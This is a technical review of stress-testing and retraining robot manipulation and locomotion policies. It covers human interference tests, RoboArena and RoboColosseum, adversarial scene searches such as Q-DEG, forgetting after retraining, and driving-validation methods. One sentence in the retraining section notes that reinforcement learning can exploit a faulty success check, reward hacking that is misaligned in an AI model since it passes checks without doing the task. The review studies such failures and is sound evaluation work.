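Some failures are too dangerous or expensive to reproduce on a real robot. A tester can replace a child with a dummy, boiling water with cold water and a wine glass with a plastic one. But a plastic glass is lighter and less slippery, so the robot may hold it when it would have dropped the real one. Testers will therefore probably reproduce mild failures far more often than severe ones, and will know less about whether the severe ones happen on real robots.

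### Failures that simulation never shows

In Hickok's tests, 57 of the 146 real failures occurred in layouts where the same policy had succeeded in simulation. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated trials but in only three of nine real ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. A search over object positions would not have found this failure, because the bin was too heavy in every simulated scene.

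Errors in the physics can also turn failures into successes. In 19 of LingBot-VA's successful rollouts, the engine threw an object. Some of these rollouts succeeded because the can happened to land back in the basket. Ten of the 19 failed when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the slower separation. They also found objects in the RoboLab benchmark that stayed stuck to a gripper after it opened.

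To look for missed failures, a tester has to rebuild scenes in which the simulated robot succeeded, as Fremont and colleagues did. This works well only if the simulator misses many failures, as it did with the light bin. In the example with 10,000 scenes, 20 of the 9,722 simulated successes are real failures. A tester who rebuilt 50 of those 9,722 scenes at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding a missed failure, and would need to rebuild roughly 1,500 for a 95% chance. By contrast, rebuilding 50 of the 278 reported failures would be enough to show that most of them are false.

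## People who disturb the robot during physical tests

Tests that rebuild simulated scenes on a real robot cover only situations that somebody simulated. A person standing next to the robot can try other situations and interfere while it works. The tester might slide the mug away as the gripper approaches, hold a board in front of the arm, push a humanoid from the side, or ask a robot already carrying the mug to the rack to put it in the sink instead.

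### What interference exposes

A test in which nothing but the robot moves rarely shows that a policy acts on outdated images, because an old image of a mug is as good as a new one if the mug has stayed in place. Suppose a VLA takes a picture, computes for 0.1 seconds and then carries out a one-second chunk of movements, so that the last movement relies on a picture that is 1.1 seconds old. If the tester moves the mug just after the picture, the arm will keep reaching for the old position for about a second, whereas it will adjust with little delay if the tester moves the mug just before the next picture.

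General language models can be much slower. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of real-robot test sites where a language model directly controls some of the arms. The model gets camera images, takes up to 120 seconds to choose one movement, and gets new images only when that movement has ended. If someone moves the mug while the model is choosing, the arm will go to where the mug used to be.

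Interference also tests recovery. A policy that learned from successful demonstrations was trained on few examples of a mug slipping out of the gripper. If it grasps well from every standard starting position, the standard test won't show what it does after a slip, but a tester can find out at once by pulling the mug out of the gripper. The robot may look for the mug and try again, or it may move to the rack without the mug and open its empty gripper there.

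Blocking the arm shows whether it stops or pushes harder. Changing the request during a run shows whether the policy still responds to language. A policy that infers its task from the scene will finish the original task instead. The RoboColosseum prompt for language models already allows for such changes, because it tells the model that the operator may send feedback during a run and to trust that feedback.

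Simulators can do some of this too. LIBERO-Pro2.0, for example, moves an object's destination during the rollout. But somebody had to program that change, whereas a person at a physical test can just put a lid on the pan or hand the robot the mug.

### From snatching robots to human opponents

The first opponents in this line of research were robots, used for training. In *Supervision via Competition* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and Gupta trained a two-armed robot to grasp objects while an adversary tried to make it drop them, either by shaking the gripper or by snatching the object with the other arm. A weak grasp that would have passed an ordinary check therefore counted as a failure. The robot later grasped 82% of new objects, compared with 68% for one trained without an adversary.

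*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) used people as adversaries. A person watched a simulated arm grasp an object and chose a direction in which to pull it away. The arm learned to grasp significantly better than one that trained without an opponent. Both results are old and concern only grasping. They show that interference gives a robot useful information while it learns, but they don't test how well a person can find the weaknesses of a finished policy.

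### Testers who choose the task

In the largest physical tests today, people can set up the rollout largely as they like but cannot change anything while it runs. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) uses a network of testers at seven universities, all with the same type of Franka arm on a mobile table. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the tester only their network addresses. The tester arranges any scene, writes any instruction, and runs the two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. They then score each policy's progress from 0 to 100, pick the better one and explain why.

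The network made 612 such comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, Atreya and colleagues also ran every policy on every task, which took 4,284 rollouts. The ranking from the pairwise comparisons was closer to this complete ranking than a ranking from conventional tests at a single site was.

RoboColosseum applies the same idea on a larger scale. (It is separate from the simulation platform in *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026).) Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, its testers made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, food courts, parks and factories. The project employs up to 30 full-time operators. O'Shei (2026) reports in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* that the partners plan to publish every rollout, including the failures. Others could then search the recordings for accidental disturbances.

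The eight systems (five VLAs and three general language models) failed most attempts even when nobody interfered. They succeeded in 30.7% of attempts at tasks that testers rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and in 0.4% of attempts at tasks rated 9 or 10. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task, such as stacking or opening.

Neither protocol has the tester disturb the robot. That seems right for now for most of these policies, because a tester learns little by disturbing a robot that usually fails anyway. Suppose a disturbance halves the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, a tester needs about 13 rollouts with the disturbance and 13 without it if the undisturbed robot succeeds 90% of the time, but about 120 of each if it succeeds 30% of the time.

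In a separate part of RoboColosseum, Nguyen and colleagues gave five VLAs 100 demonstrations of each task and then tested them 25 times per task. π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of trials on a two-armed robot and 84.0% on a Franka arm, often enough that a tester would probably learn a lot about it by moving the cups or blocking an arm. But on the Unitree G1 humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks even once.

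### One hundred people against a walking robot

Shi and colleagues measured how good people are at finding a policy's weaknesses. They invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple a simulated four-legged robot. The robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s, using the simpler of their two policies, which they had trained without random pushes. The volunteers could use joysticks to push the body with up to 100 N along each horizontal axis and to change the robot's sideways speed and turning rate. Each had five minutes to topple the robot after learning the controls.

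Three of the 100 succeeded. The table compares them with a learned adversary. To make the comparison fairer, Shi and colleagues hid the joint positions from the adversary and let it change its output only five times a second.

| Attacker | Average time until the fall (s) | Average roll rate during the fall (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner 1 | 4.0 | 1.77 |
| Winner 2 | 5.8 | 1.53 |
| Winner 3 | 11.5 | 2.80 |
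| Learned adversary | 1.38 | 5.04 |

The adversary was clearly the better attacker, and its falls were more violent. But it had a whole training run to practise, while the volunteers had time for perhaps 30 attempts of ten seconds each. The result shows that people rarely find this weakness in five minutes, but not how many would find it in a week, as an engineer who works on the robot every day might.

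I would not expect the same result for a robot arm in a kitchen.

The volunteers controlled four numbers with preset limits, so they only had to find the right timing and direction, which is what a learned adversary does best. In a kitchen, much of the difficulty is thinking of which disturbances to try. People know that a child may take the mug back, that a sleeve can cover a camera and that a wet plate slides. A program can try these only if someone has included them in its search space.

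The adversary also needs far more rollouts than a real arm can provide. At one minute per attempt, a thousand attempts take almost 17 hours, and the scene must be reset each time. On hardware, a person who tries ten well-chosen disturbances may therefore search more effectively, although no one seems to have published this comparison for manipulation. The two can also work together. If a tester discovers that the robot fails when someone takes the mug back, a program can search in simulation for the worst moment to take it.

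### Rules for a fair test

When Shi and colleagues put their real robot on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the original competition policy quickly lost its balance and the retrained one coped better. This result is encouraging, but disturbances by hand are hard to repeat because an operator never gives two policies exactly the same push.

Written limits help with this, and they also keep the task feasible. If the tester pulls the mug away every time the gripper comes near, no robot can succeed. The limits below are invented examples for one arm and one humanoid:

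| Disturbance | Limit | What to record | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the mug | Once, by at most 15 cm, within reach | Time, old and new position | Mug on the rack |
| Block the arm | Foam board on a pole, for 3 seconds | Contact force and duration | Arm yields, then finishes |
| Push the body | Padded pole, at most 100 N for 0.2 seconds | Force over time, direction, which foot is down | No fall, nobody hit |
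| Change the request | One new instruction after the grasp | Wording and time | New task done |

The duration of each push has to be recorded along with its force. A 100 N push would add about 0.6 m/s to the speed of a 35 kg humanoid if it lasted 0.2 seconds and 1.4 m/s if it lasted half a second, assuming the robot's feet did nothing to resist. When the disturbance happens matters just as much for a policy that outputs actions in chunks. A program can choose the disturbance and its timing at random and signal both to the tester with a beep. The video then shows when the tester actually acted.

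The tester shouldn't know which policy is running. Hiding the name may not be enough, because language models in RoboColosseum act much less often than VLAs, and an experienced operator can probably tell them apart. Having a second person judge success from recordings with the pauses cut out helps. The policies should also take turns in random order, so that fading daylight or a worn gripper affects them equally.

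A small test provides only weak evidence about which policy is better, even with matched pairs. Suppose two policies face the same 20 disturbances. They do equally well in 12, and one policy does better in seven of the other eight. Two equally good policies would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

Weak policies may fail before they reach a disturbance that comes late in the task. In a RoboColosseum task of putting a cube in a drawer, 12% to 48% of trials, depending on the policy, failed before the robot lifted the cube. A tester who interferes only after the lift would disturb the weakest policy in about half of its trials, and those would be its better ones. The report should give the number of trials that reached the disturbance and the share of those that recovered.

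Testers need to fix the number of trials beforehand. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time and the tester stops at the first failure, the reported success rate will average only about 60%. Safety is a good reason to stop early, but the tester should report the early stop with the score. Nguyen and colleagues stopped GR00T N1.7 after nine trials with a microwave and LingBot-VLA v2 after one trial with a drawer, and counted the remaining trials as failures. Both policies therefore have a reported success rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, but nine failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 28%. A single failure is almost no evidence of the true rate, so "stopped as unsafe after one trial" would be more informative than 0%.

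### Testers who learn a policy's weaknesses

A good tester repeats disturbances that make the robot fail, which can give equally robust policies different success rates. Suppose two policies each fail under one of four disturbances, though not the same one, and always succeed under the other three. With random disturbances, both would succeed 75% of the time. A tester who tries each disturbance until one causes a failure, then repeats that one, might find the first policy's weakness on the first try and the second policy's on the fourth. After 20 rollouts each, the first policy would have no successes and the second would have three.

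Choosing the task has a similar effect. Atreya and colleagues consider it an advantage that testers can set harder tasks as policies improve, but a success rate from one year then can't be compared with one from the next. Nguyen and colleagues try to correct for this by estimating each task's difficulty $\beta_t$ together with each policy's ability $\theta_p$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_p - \beta_t)}}.$$

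A policy has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and about a 12% chance if the task is two units harder. However, each of the 5,699 comparisons used a different task, so the estimate for each task is based on two rollouts and one tester's difficulty rating. Testers record that rating along with the results, and someone who has just watched both robots fail may well rate the task as harder.

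The rankings also depend on where the tests take place. When Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two random halves, the rankings from the two halves matched on the order of about 85% of pairs of systems for the Franka arm and the two-armed robot. For the cheap SO-101 arm, they matched on only 59%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

It seems best to separate looking for failures from measuring them. Testers first spend the same amount of time attacking each policy in any way the safety rules allow, and list the failures. They then combine the disturbances from all the lists and apply them to every policy in random order, without adapting to how the policy responds. The resulting success rates can be compared across policies for those disturbances, but they don't measure performance in ordinary use.

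### The danger to testers

Testers block a robot's arm or push a humanoid to find out how it reacts, so they have to be close to it before they know what it will do. A falling humanoid can land on the tester, and an arm that pushes harder against an obstacle can trap a hand. RoboColosseum limits the joint positions and the size of each joint movement for every policy. These limits prevent sudden lunges, but a slow arm can still crush a finger.

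Testers can reduce the risk with long padded poles, a marked area that nobody enters while the robot moves, and a second person whose only job is to hold the emergency stop. A safety line can catch a humanoid before it hits the floor, if it is slack enough not to hold the robot up. Shi and colleagues kept their attacks on the real robot to flat ground for safety. The most dangerous disturbances, such as a hard push at the top of a staircase, belong in a simulator or in tests with a dummy and a machine that does the pushing.

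## Retraining policies on the failures found

Developers improve a policy by repeatedly finding scenes in which it fails, obtaining correct behaviour for those scenes and retraining the policy on that behaviour. Obtaining the correct behaviour is the hardest step, because a failed rollout doesn't show what the robot should have done. If a robot is supposed to put a mug on a rack and its gripper closes 2 cm to the left of the mug, an engineer can see the mistake, but imitation learning needs the whole sequence of movements that would have put the mug on the rack.

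### Where the correct behaviour comes from

People can demonstrate the correct behavior. In *RECALL*, Karli and Fitzgerald (2026) ran π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs its actions as tokens, on ten long LIBERO tasks. When a second program flagged the policy as uncertain, an expert finished the task from that point. Training on these demonstrations together with the old data raised the success rate from 59.8% to 72.4%. The same number of demonstrations from the normal starting positions raised it only to 60.2%. Both results are slightly inflated because they come from the best of several saved versions of the policy. If ten versions were equally good and each was tested on 500 rollouts, the best would score about 3 points above its true success rate, which is too little to explain a 12-point difference. Developers can also choose the conditions in which people record demonstrations, as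 Majumdar and colleagues did using RoboART's predictions.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The policy tries the failing scene many times, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. Goel and colleagues repaired their plug-insertion policy this way, but before retraining it already succeeded in 25% and 45% of simulated attempts with the changed plugs. A policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has almost nothing to learn from, unless the reward also gives credit for partial progress. Reinforcement learning also teaches a policy to exploit mistakes in the oracle. For example, if a faulty check counts untouched objects as lifted, the policy will learn not to touch them.

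Retraining on failures mostly happens in simulation because a real arm can't make thousands of attempts. In *F4R* (2026), an agent diagnoses failures of a real robot and rebuilds each one as a simulated table-top scene. The policy trains in these scenes and then runs on the real robot again, where its new failures start the next round. This ensures that the policy trains on failures that happen on the real robot, but the robot has to make each mistake before it can be corrected.

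A program can also work out the correct movements. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave a language-model agent 16 scripted skills, such as retrying a grasp or changing the gripper's width. The agent studies a failed rollout, combines skills into a repair and runs it in simulation. If the repair works, the movements become training data. Three policies passed 92 of 1,200 tests before retraining and 683 of 1,200 new tests afterwards.

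Most of the gain is probably real, although the old tests may have been harder because Liao and colleagues had selected them to cause failures. Two of the policies had passed only 16% of randomly generated tests before retraining, compared with 56% of the new tests afterwards. Liao and colleagues also reran each failed test five times, but they don't say whether a later success counted as a pass. On a real arm, π0.5 failed all 80 tests before retraining and passed 46 afterwards. Many of the remaining simulated failures came from jitter or erratic movements, and Liao and colleagues don't expect more data of this kind to fix them.

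*FailSafe* (2025) generates failures and recovery movements together, and keeps a recovery only if it leads to a completed task. Both systems need a simulator that provides the position of everything in the scene, and suitable skills that someone has already scripted.

The policy itself is the easiest source of new training data. If it succeeds in one of four attempts at a difficult scene, the successful rollout can serve as a demonstration. This needs no expert or scripted skills, but it can't teach the policy anything it never manages to do.

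### Q-DEG

*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's own successes for retraining. Its method, Q-DEG, is a companion to Q-DIG. Q-DEG keeps the instruction fixed and varies 25 parameters of the scene: the positions of the objects, the camera's position and angle, the lamp's position, and the colours of the background and of reflected light.

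CMA-ES proposes eight scenes at a time. If a scene doesn't match the instruction, for example because the bowl is far from the plate in "pick up the bowl next to the plate", an optimisation program changes the positions as little as possible to make it match. The policy then tries each scene four times. A scene's score is its failure rate, except that it scores zero if all four attempts fail.

This rule excludes impossible scenes and guarantees at least one success to learn from. It also excludes many scenes that are possible but very hard. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time in a scene, all four rollouts will fail about two times in three, and Q-DEG will treat the scene as worthless.

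To keep the scenes varied, Q-DEG stores them in an archive of 100 × 100 cells. It assigns each scene to a cell by taking the policy's embedding just before the policy chooses its first actions and compressing it to two numbers, which keep about half of the variation. Two scenes that look different to a person can therefore share a cell if the network processes them similarly.

Each cell has a threshold $t$ that starts at zero. A scene with score $f$ earns CMA-ES a reward of $f - t$, minus a penalty for any repair, and the threshold then rises:

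$$t \leftarrow 0.9\,t + 0.1\max(f, t).$$

In a cell with a score of 0.75, the first scene earns a reward of 0.75, the second 0.675 and the eleventh only 0.26, so the search gradually shifts to other cells. When no proposal earns a positive reward, the search restarts from the worst scene in a randomly chosen cell.

For retraining, Q-DEG takes the shortest successful rollout from each scene that also produced failures. It uses only one per scene because imitation learning can work poorly when the data contains several different solutions to the same scene. It adds 10% of the policy's original training data to limit forgetting.

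### What the retraining achieved

Zhao and colleagues gave each search 3,200 rollouts, or 800 scenes, and kept a fifth of the difficult scenes out of training. They also ran two simpler searches, random sampling near the default scene and plain CMA-ES. The table shows success rates before and after retraining with Q-DEG, on the default LIBERO-Spatial tasks and on the scenes held out from each search:

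| Policy | Default tasks | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 96.8% → 89.6% | 29.2% → 48.7% | 27.9% → 29.8% | 54.8% → 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.2% → 93.8% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 47.2% → 69.1% |
| π0.5 | 98.4% → 95.6% | 77.4% → 88.1% | 55.0% → 58.0% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

π0.5 improved by 44 points on the Q-DEG scenes, while π0-FAST's gain of 1.3 points there could easily be chance. All three policies got worse at the default tasks. π0.5's drop looks small, but its failures rose from 8 to 22 in 500 rollouts, or from about one job in 60 to one in 23. π0-FAST's failures rose from 16 to 52.

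Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the mix of scenes in the robot's home. If the unusual scenes are an equal mix of the three kinds in the table, retraining helps π0.5 overall when more than about one scene in eight is unusual, but it helps π0-FAST only when nearly half are.

The results for π0.5 with other training scenes show how much the search contributed. For "Uniform", Zhao and colleagues drew every parameter evenly from its full range, without a search.

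| π0.5 retrained on successes in | Default tasks | Random scenes | CMA-ES scenes | Q-DEG scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | 98.4% | 77.4% | 55.0% | 38.0% |
| Random scenes near the default | 85.6% | 78.0% | 49.4% | 61.8% |
| Uniform scenes | 94.0% | 76.8% | 60.2% | 71.7% |
| CMA-ES scenes | 93.6% | 83.3% | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Q-DEG scenes | 95.6% | 88.1% | 58.0% | 81.8% |

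Uniform sampling achieved about three quarters of Q-DEG's gain on Q-DEG's own scenes and did slightly better than Q-DEG on the CMA-ES scenes. For a policy as strong as π0.5, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from practising in varied scenes, however the developer finds them. But while uniform sampling found 179 usable scenes for π0.5, it found only 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. These weaker policies failed nearly every time so far from their training data, so they need a search that stays close to what they can already do.

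Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real Kinova arm with two tasks, reaching for a bowl in the middle of the table and for one next to a plate. They trained the policy on 40 simulated demonstrations per task and ran each search for 832 simulated rollouts. For a fair comparison, they trained the original policy for the same extra amount on its old demonstrations. They report that the Q-DEG version did better than the original and the versions retrained with the two simpler searches. The original often moved to the same empty spot beside the bowl, as if it had memorised a location.

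This is encouraging evidence that the repair carries over to hardware, but the test was easy and small. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the right bowl, so the arm didn't have to lift anything. With 20 trials per task, if one version succeeded 7 times, another would need about 15 successes for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Turning failing shapes into training data

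Goel and colleagues' search for object shapes that make grasps fail took up to four hours per object, too slow to supply a large training set. For a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness*, Goel (2026) trained a diffusion model called CrashGen on the results of earlier searches. Given a point cloud of a new object's surface, CrashGen takes seconds to propose a deformation meant to make a grasp fail. It produced at least one variant that caused a failure for over 80% of objects it had not seen in training.

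Grasping suits this approach because a simulator can try many grasps on a new shape and record which ones hold. Goel retrained the grasp predictor Contact-GraspNet on a mixture of original and deformed objects. On new objects, its success improved by up to 21% in simulation and up to 30% on a real arm, compared with a version retrained only on original objects. The comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from using shapes that cause failures or from using more varied shapes in general. This matters because random deformations had already caused most of the drop in the earlier grasping tests.

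### Forgetting ordinary tasks

A network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training on difficult scenes can make it worse at easy ones. When Karli and Fitzgerald retrained a policy only on the new recovery demonstrations, its overall success rate fell to 28.4%. On the five tasks that the new demonstrations covered, it fell to 0.4%, probably because most of the demonstrations began partway through a task and so didn't show the robot how to start.

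Mixing in all the old data prevented this. Success was then 95.6% on the other five tasks and reached 49.2% on the covered tasks. Karli and Fitzgerald also tried much smaller training steps, and a penalty on changing the weights that mattered most for the old tasks. Both protected the old skills, but overall success was only 62.8% with the smaller steps and 61.4% with the penalty, hardly better than before retraining.

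Other papers disagree about how serious forgetting is. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when a policy learns from one set of real demonstrations after another. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that performance on old tasks drops but that much of the underlying knowledge survives. Zhao and colleagues cite the second paper to justify mixing in a little old data, but this wasn't enough to protect π0-FAST.

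Forgetting also depends on the training method. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained VLAs on one task after another and saw little forgetting with reinforcement learning but catastrophic forgetting with supervised training. Supervised training pushes the network towards the demonstrated action even if the policy would almost never choose it. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions the policy already takes, so it usually has to change the network less. By this argument, training on the policy's own successes should also cause less forgetting than training on an expert's, but none of these experiments compares the two directly.

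### Repairing only the failures found

A policy may learn the particular scenes it trained on and still fail in similar ones. π0.5 gained 44 points on scenes from the search that supplied its training data but only 3 on the CMA-ES scenes, even though both searches varied the same 25 parameters in the same simulator. Retraining on Q-DIG's wordings likewise hardly helped OpenVLA-OFT with instructions from another generator. Goel and colleagues retrained their policy separately for each changed plug and tested each version only on the plug it was retrained for, so their real-arm results don't show whether retraining on one shape helps with another.

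More varied training scenes help, most clearly with OpenVLA-OFT. It succeeded in 75.8% of rollouts in the CMA-ES scenes after training on Q-DEG's scenes, compared with 48.3% after training on the CMA-ES scenes themselves, which varied much less.

Failed rollouts could also teach a policy what to avoid. Q-DEG discards them, which Zhao and colleagues name as a limitation. *Failing Forward* (2026) uses failed rollouts in training and reports a higher success rate than from training on successes alone or on successes and corrections.

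### Caution and lost abilities

Training against the worst case can make a robot too careful to be useful. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, studied a wheeled robot that follows a person using a laser scanner. They trained its network $f$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}(y_i, f(x_i)) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x \in D_j}\mathcal{L}(z_j, f(x)).$$

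The first term is the average error on ordinary examples. The second penalizes the network's worst error on each $D_j$, a set of scans that must all get a safe answer $z_j$. Here, the sets contained scans with an obstacle less than 20 cm away, and any answer except driving forward was safe.

With ordinary training, the robot completed all seven test courses, although some artificial scans could make the network output a command to drive into a large object 10 cm ahead. Training with three increasingly strict versions of the safety rule prevented this, but the robot completed only five, four and none of the courses, respectively. Under the two milder rules, it failed only when it had to drive forward, for example along a narrow hallway. Lechner and colleagues prove that this kind of training tends to move errors out of the protected sets, and argue that the errors gather near the borders of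 those sets, where a scan is safe but resembles a dangerous one.

Larger networks and better training have since reduced the ordinary accuracy that models lose when trained on attacks. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, tested 456 models and concluded that this loss still outweighs the gain in robustness. That seems right for simulated driving, where no model trained on attacks could handle autumn or night scenes, which were missing from the training data. For recognising hand gestures, the conclusion seems too pessimistic. The best large model trained on attacks classified 88.9% of new images correctly, compared with 94.1% for the best ordinary model, and it resisted most attacks, while the ordinary model resisted almost none.

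These experiments used small pixel changes or guaranteed safety rules, both much stricter than retraining on a few hundred kitchen scenes. Milder adversarial training can avoid most of the loss in performance, as it did for the quadruped that Shi and colleagues retrained.

A retrained policy can also lose an ability that neither the attack nor the benchmark tests. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) searched for a spotlight setting that would make SmolVLA, a small VLA, fail. The worst setting cut its success rate on LIBERO-Object from 89.4% to zero. A version trained on images with randomly changed colours succeeded in 93.2% of rollouts under attack and 89.8% under normal light, so the failure appeared to be completely repaired.

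But this version did just as well with black-and-white images, so it had learned to ignore colour. On a real arm told to pick up either the red or the blue ball, it succeeded 48.8% of the time under normal light, no better than picking at random, compared with 78.8% for the version without this training. Watanabe and colleagues then varied brightness and saturation but not hue. Success rose to 95.0% under normal light and was 88.8% under attack. With π0.5, the same change raised success under attack from 18.8% to 55.0%, but under normal light only from 47.5% to 51.3%. π0.5 often picked the wrong colour even before the training.

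Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a VLA's image network to give similar outputs for clean and attacked images, and report that this restores much of the success lost to attacks on LIBERO. However, LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to tell identical shapes apart by colour, so that benchmark alone can't rule out a loss of this ability.

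### Testing a retrained policy

Once developers have trained on a set of failures, success on that set no longer measures safety. Suppose a robot fails in 2% of jobs, and the failures are spread evenly over 200 kinds of scene. A search finds 50 of these kinds, and retraining fixes the failures in all of them. The robot now passes every test in those 50 kinds of scene but still fails in 1.5% of jobs. If retraining also made it fail in another 1% of ordinary jobs, it would be less reliable than before, even though it still passed all those tests.

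Holding back some of the scenes, as Zhao and colleagues did, is better but leaves two problems. Scenes from one search are often slight variations of each other, so a held-out scene may be nearly the same as one in the training set. The search also targeted the old policy's failures, which puts that policy at a disadvantage in any comparison on these scenes. If two policies each fail in 5% of scenes and their failures are unrelated, the second will succeed in 95% of the scenes where the first fails, although it is no better overall.

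This may explain part of π0.5's improvement. Retraining on random scenes near the default made the policy worse at the default tasks and hardly better at random scenes, yet its success on the Q-DEG scenes rose by 24 points. This can't explain all of the improvement, because the same retraining lowered success on the CMA-ES scenes, which also came from a search against the old policy.

A fresh search against the retrained policy avoids this bias and can find failures that the retraining caused. It should have the same budget as the first search and use a new random seed. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a search. Shi and colleagues trained a new adversary after each round of retraining. This showed that a robot retrained to withstand pushes from one side still fell when pushed from the other.

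Even a new search misses the failures that its method cannot find. Q-DEG never reports a scene in which all four rollouts fail, however often a developer runs it. Developers can therefore reserve another method for testing and keep the failures it finds out of training. They might retrain on Q-DEG's scenes and leave the final test to people who move the mug and reword the request. If the developers fix the failures those people find, they need new testers or a new method to test the next version.

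The old failures are still worth rerunning after every update, because a later round of training can undo an earlier repair.

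## Whether methods from automated driving carry over

A developer who has retrained a robot policy and searched it again for failures still has to decide whether it is good enough to sell. Developers of automated cars have faced that decision for years and have built test methods, scenario languages and a safety standard to help them make it. But some of these methods rely on facts about roads that may not hold in a kitchen.

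### How developers validate automated cars

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances at each time step, such as a pedestrian's movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Among all the sequences that end in a crash, it tries to find the one with the largest value of

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the state of the car and its surroundings. Suppose a pedestrian's speed varies around its usual value according to a normal distribution, independently at each of ten steps. Walking half a standard deviation too fast at every step lowers the sum by $10 \times 0.5^2/2 = 1.25$, while a single lunge of four standard deviations lowers it by $4^2/2 = 8$. If both end in a crash, the program prefers the fast walker, who is about 850 times as likely.

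*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures of an automated car than the tree search used earlier for aircraft, and did so more efficiently. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the method tends to return crashes the car could not have avoided and keeps finding the same types. Building knowledge about driving into the search reduced both problems.

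Other researchers estimate how often failures happen. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) simulated a car among five others on 2 km of a Californian motorway. They modelled how people drive there from public traffic recordings, then used the cross-entropy method to shift about 500 numbers that set the other cars' positions, speeds and driving styles. This produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling, but the gain in precision could be smaller. At the strictest threshold in one test, where about one rollout in 80,000 counted as dangerous, plain sampling would have needed about 2.5 times as many rollouts to give an equally precise estimate.

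Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, saved far more by changing very little of the traffic. They took recordings from two projects, the larger of which covers 34.9 million miles driven by 2,842 vehicles, and calculated how often people brake, accelerate or change lanes in each situation. The simulated cars normally follow these frequencies. At critical moments, one of them instead favours manoeuvres with a high value of

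$$\text{criticality} = P(\text{manoeuvre}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{manoeuvre}).$$

Suppose a nearby car cuts in with probability 0.0001 and brakes hard with probability 0.001. The cut-in would cause a crash half the time, and the hard braking 1% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities gives criticalities of 0.00005 and 0.00001, so when the program samples by criticality, it picks the cut-in five times as often as the braking. If half the draws follow the recorded frequencies instead, the cut-in happens in about 42% of all draws, and a crash that follows it counts as about 1/4,200 of a crash.

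The program avoided the collapse of weights that importance sampling usually suffers with so many variables by changing fewer than 2% of the nearby cars' manoeuvres. It needed about 500 times fewer tests than plain sampling for one driving program and 6,000 times fewer for another. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains a neural network to choose the manoeuvres, using data only from critical moments. The researchers also drove a real car among virtual traffic on two test tracks. They report that their tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

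Scenario languages let testers describe a family of scenes at once. In Scenic, a short program can specify that another car is 10 to 30 m ahead and will brake with a force in a given range, and the software then draws as many specific scenes as the tester wants. *VAST* (2026) tests the driving software Autoware using Scenic rather than the industry standard OpenSCENARIO, because probabilities and constraints are core features of Scenic. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, searches for failures among the scenes a Scenic program describes. Fremont and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI together in their tests with the hesitating pedestrian.

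### From test results to a safety case

An operational design domain is the stated conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to operate, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Scenario databases list the events that a car may meet in those conditions, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian stepping out, with a range for each parameter. Testers take many of these events from recorded traffic. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) instead combines road conditions with 21 driving behaviours, and proposes checking how well fleet logs cover those behaviours.

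ISO 21448 is a safety standard for road vehicles that covers hazards arising when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. The standard sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Testing should reveal unknown hazards so that engineers can remove or reduce them. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that developers must also show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion, and must keep monitoring vehicles after release.

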